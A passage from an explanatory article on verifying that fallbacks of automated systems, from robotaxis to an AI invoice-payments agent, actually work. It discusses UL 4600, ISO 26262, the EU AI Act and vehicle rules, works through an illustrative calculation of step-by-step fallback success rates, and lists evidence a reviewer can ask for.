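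In UL 4600's snow example, a team that excludes snow from the ODD must still argue that the car can end a trip with an in-lane stop when unexpected snow falls. It must also show that snow will be rare enough locally for the extra risk of these stops to be acceptable. If the company expands from a city where snow interrupts one trip in 100,000 to a city where it interrupts one in 1,000, the same stop adds 100 times as much risk per trip. Repeating the original tests of the stop would not reveal this change.

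UL 4600 leaves out the human side of a handoff, so this can also go unexamined. UL gives the example of a car designed to warn its driver ten seconds before handing over control. The standard covers whether the car gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough, whether the person is a qualified driver or whether they are sitting in the right position. The same limit applies to remote driving. A safety case can therefore meet the standard even if the fallback depends on somebody who can't respond in time, so a reviewer has to ask for separate evidence about people.

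Sometimes the gap is in the description of what the system is for. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, takes that description as its starting point. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example. If the description of a driving system doesn't require it to adapt to bad road surfaces, engineers who follow the standard won't look for malfunctions on them or add a safeguard. Similarly, if nobody specifies how long a payment freeze must last, the team can pass every test it has planned without checking that the freeze lasts through a weekend.

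An assessment report may not reveal these gaps. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide that a principal contributor to the standard last updated in 2021, the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company as the developers. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical substance. The report covers how far the case conforms to the standard but not its contents. A customer with only this report can't tell what evidence supports the fallback and should ask for the relevant part of the case.

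### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a team has measured how often its agent's fallback succeeds at each step, counting only the problems that got through the previous steps. The figures are invented.

| Step | Success rate | Problems still on course, out of 1,000 | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the problem | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| Decides correctly | 98% | 931 | 19 |
| Acts in time | 95% | 884 | 47 |
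| Reaches the right state | 97% | 858 | 26 |
| Holds that state | 99% | 849 | 9 |

The overall success rate is the product of the five:

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.849

The fallback works about 85% of the time. A test that starts the freeze on command and records only whether it finishes in time would show a 95% success rate, implying a failure rate of 5% when the real one is about 15%. The 85% estimate treats timing and the state reached as separate steps, and it leaves out resuming the batch. If resumption succeeds 98% of the time, the overall success rate falls to 83%.

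Perfect noticing or perfect timing alone would raise the 85% to 89.4%. Perfecting one of the other steps would raise it less, to 87.6% for reaching the right state, 86.7% for the decision and 85.8% for holding. The team should usually start with noticing, because nobody knows to step in when a problem raises no alarm, whereas a late freeze still alerts the finance director. A more sensitive trigger may also stop more good batches, so the team has to recheck the decision rate afterwards. To reach 99% overall, every step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

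If nobody has measured how often the harness detects a problem, the overall rate could be anything from zero to 89.4%, the product of the other four rates. A team that leaves detection out of the calculation is in effect assuming that it is perfect. If the true detection rate is 60%, the fallback works only 54% of the time. If the team has good evidence that the detection rate is at least 80%, it can report an overall range of 72% to 89%. The detection rate is the one most likely to be missing, because undetected problems leave no entry in the harness's log. Somebody has to look for them in batches that appeared to finish normally.

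The rates must also come from conditions that match real failures. In a drill, the team starts the clock when it injects the fault, but the harness may detect a real problem late, leaving less time to freeze. If the freeze happens in time in 95% of drills but only 80% of real cases, the overall rate is about 72%.

*Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) applies a more general form of this method to robotaxi fleets. Its event sequence diagrams start from one event, such as a fault on the road, and branch at each later step towards different outcomes. Fault trees show why a step might fail. The frequency of each outcome is the frequency of the first event multiplied by the probabilities along the branch.

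If the payments agent has 200 problems a year, its fallback fails in about 30 of them. It overlooks ten, decides wrongly in four, acts too late in nine, reaches the wrong state in five and fails to hold the state in two. Some of these failures cost more than others, which the overall success rate of 85% doesn't show. Money from an overlooked wrong payment may be impossible to recover, while the bank may reject a duplicate payment from a batch that somebody restarted too early. For robotaxis, Correa-Jullian and colleagues say that limited operating data and restrictions on sharing it hinder safety analysis, so a reviewer should ask where any precise probabilities came from.

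### What the rules require

A legal duty to have a fallback is different from a duty to show that it works.

| Rule | Must there be a fallback? | Must somebody show that it works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, a way to halt in a safe state | Yes, through Articles 9 and 11 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, backup plans are optional | Only as part of showing robustness |
| EU rules for fully automated cars | Yes, a minimal risk manoeuvre | Yes, through type approval, with little detail on what follows the stop |
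| US federal guidance for automated cars | The guidance is voluntary | The manufacturer assesses itself |
| UL 4600, an industry standard | Yes, where the safety argument relies on one | Yes, except for the human side of a handoff |

The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give the people who oversee them a stop button or similar procedure, but only "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *Article 15* requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may, but need not, achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

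The Act only indirectly requires providers to show that the stop works. Article 9 requires tests before a system goes on the market, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the article only requires these to suit the system's purpose. A provider might press the stop button a few times, or measure 1,000 halts and check the state after each. Article 11 also requires documentation that demonstrates compliance, which an authority can question.

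Official standards could narrow that difference, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has been published. It covers quality management, and the rest are still in development.

The European Union postponed these duties when it amended the Act in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

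Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to cars or, since the amendment, to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays a company's invoices is probably not a high-risk system, so its owner may have no duty under these articles.

For cars, UN Regulation 157 and the global rules of June 2026 both require a fallback. SAE found that the April draft of the global rules did not require manufacturers to report stops in unsafe places. Without such a requirement, a regulator can confirm that a fallback exists but has little evidence about the states it reaches on real roads.

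National systems differ in who checks the evidence. Kröger and Brettin contrast Europe's type approval, which has strict requirements, with voluntary self-assessment in the United States, where manufacturers publish safety reports. The rules also differ on how a stranded car gets moving again. The EU leaves this to the manufacturer's operating manual. In Germany, a remote supervisor must suggest another manoeuvre if the stationary car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a car that can't leave by itself. A manufacturer that sells the same car in Germany and Switzerland therefore needs different evidence for the last stage of the fallback. The Swiss evidence must include how long a driver takes to arrive.

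### What to ask, and what counts as an answer

Even if a system complies with these rules, a reviewer still has most of the work to do. The questions below apply to the payments agent, but a reviewer can adapt them to a car or robot.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures does "fails safely" cover? | A list of faults and combinations, each with the state it leads to | "All foreseeable faults" |
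| How many problems does the harness overlook? | An audit of finished batches | A rate based only on alarms |
| Why does it fall back at this point? | A pilot that counts both rescues and ruined tasks | A threshold left at the software's default |
| Does it finish in time? | Times from first evidence to confirmed effect, including runs that never finished | An average |
| What state does it reach? | The bank's own records after each fault | The agent's summary |
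| Who ends the freeze, and how soon? | Replies from the finance director during unannounced drills | Proof that a message went out |
| What does it share with the main system? | A dependency table, and a drill without the network | The word "independent" in a diagram |
| Which version did the team test? | Results for the current model, prompt, tools and permissions | Results from an older model |
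| What happened in real use? | A log of every activation and its outcome | No activations on record |

Untested defaults are easy to miss because nobody on the team chose them. Some programming libraries wait indefinitely for a reply unless the developer sets a limit. An engineer may sincerely tell the reviewer that the harness "times out" without ever having seen it happen. The reviewer can ask for the timeout setting and for the log of a run in which the bank never replied.

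Test results from an older model can be poor evidence about a newer one, even when they look thorough, because models respond differently to the same instructions. Results that don't depend on the model, such as those from a test of the bank's daily payment limit, remain valid after an upgrade.

An empty activation log may mean that nothing went wrong or that the harness failed to detect a fault. If the bank fails to confirm one payment in 1,000, an agent that has made 50,000 payments should have used its fallback about 50 times, so an empty log almost certainly means that the trigger or the logging is broken. After only 2,000 payments, the expected number is two, and there is a 14% chance of none (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). For a new agent, an empty log is normal, and the reviewer has to rely more on drills.

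If the team can't answer a question, the reviewer should enter the corresponding rate as unmeasured. Experienced engineers may be confident that the freeze would hold over a weekend, and they may be right, but their confidence doesn't justify entering 99%.

### Does every fallback need its own fallback?

If the freeze can fail, it needs a fallback, which can also fail, so one could keep adding layers without end. More layers do help at first. If the freeze leaves 30 problems a year unhandled, an independent second layer that catches 90% of them leaves three, and a third like it leaves 0.3. In practice, the layers share some causes of failure, so the gains are smaller. Each new layer can also stop good work by mistake or interfere with the others.

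A safety case doesn't need more layers of fallback once the remaining risk is acceptable. In UL's snow example, the team shows that a car will rarely stop in its lane in the snow, rather than adding a second fallback for when it does. UL 4600 leaves others to decide how much risk society should accept.

Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, warns against setting this level too low. The usual automotive definition of safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Koopman takes to mean only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall. Koopman compares this to food, which can be non-toxic without being edible.

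Simplicity also helps, because engineers can examine a simple last layer much more thoroughly than a complex one. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that might steer so hard that even a driver gripping the wheel couldn't correct it. A limit on the steering force prevents this without cameras or data about the road. The limit is always on, so it doesn't depend on detecting a problem or timing a response. The bank's daily payment limit protects the payments agent in the same way.

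The steering limit still lets through gentler errors, so it works as a last layer only because an attentive driver corrects them. From Level 3 upward, as Werling and colleagues note, designers can't rely on the driver in this way, so the complex parts that detect and respond to danger have to be much more reliable.

When no simple layer is good enough, the team can limit what the system does. Suppose the bank caps the agent's payments at £5,000 a day, and an accountant finds every wrong payment the next morning. Each unhandled problem then costs at most £5,000, and 30 of them cost at most £150,000 a year. If the company can't accept that, it could allow the agent to pay only suppliers it has paid before. If this reduces the number of problems from 200 a year to 40, about six go unhandled, and the maximum yearly cost falls to £30,000 without improving the freeze or adding another fallback.

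The regress ends when a person decides to accept the remaining risk. The assurance case should name that person and list their conditions. The finance director might accept a loss of up to £30,000 a year, provided the agent pays only known suppliers and the accountant checks its payments every morning. If the accountant goes on leave and nobody takes over the check, the agent has to stop paying invoices until somebody does.
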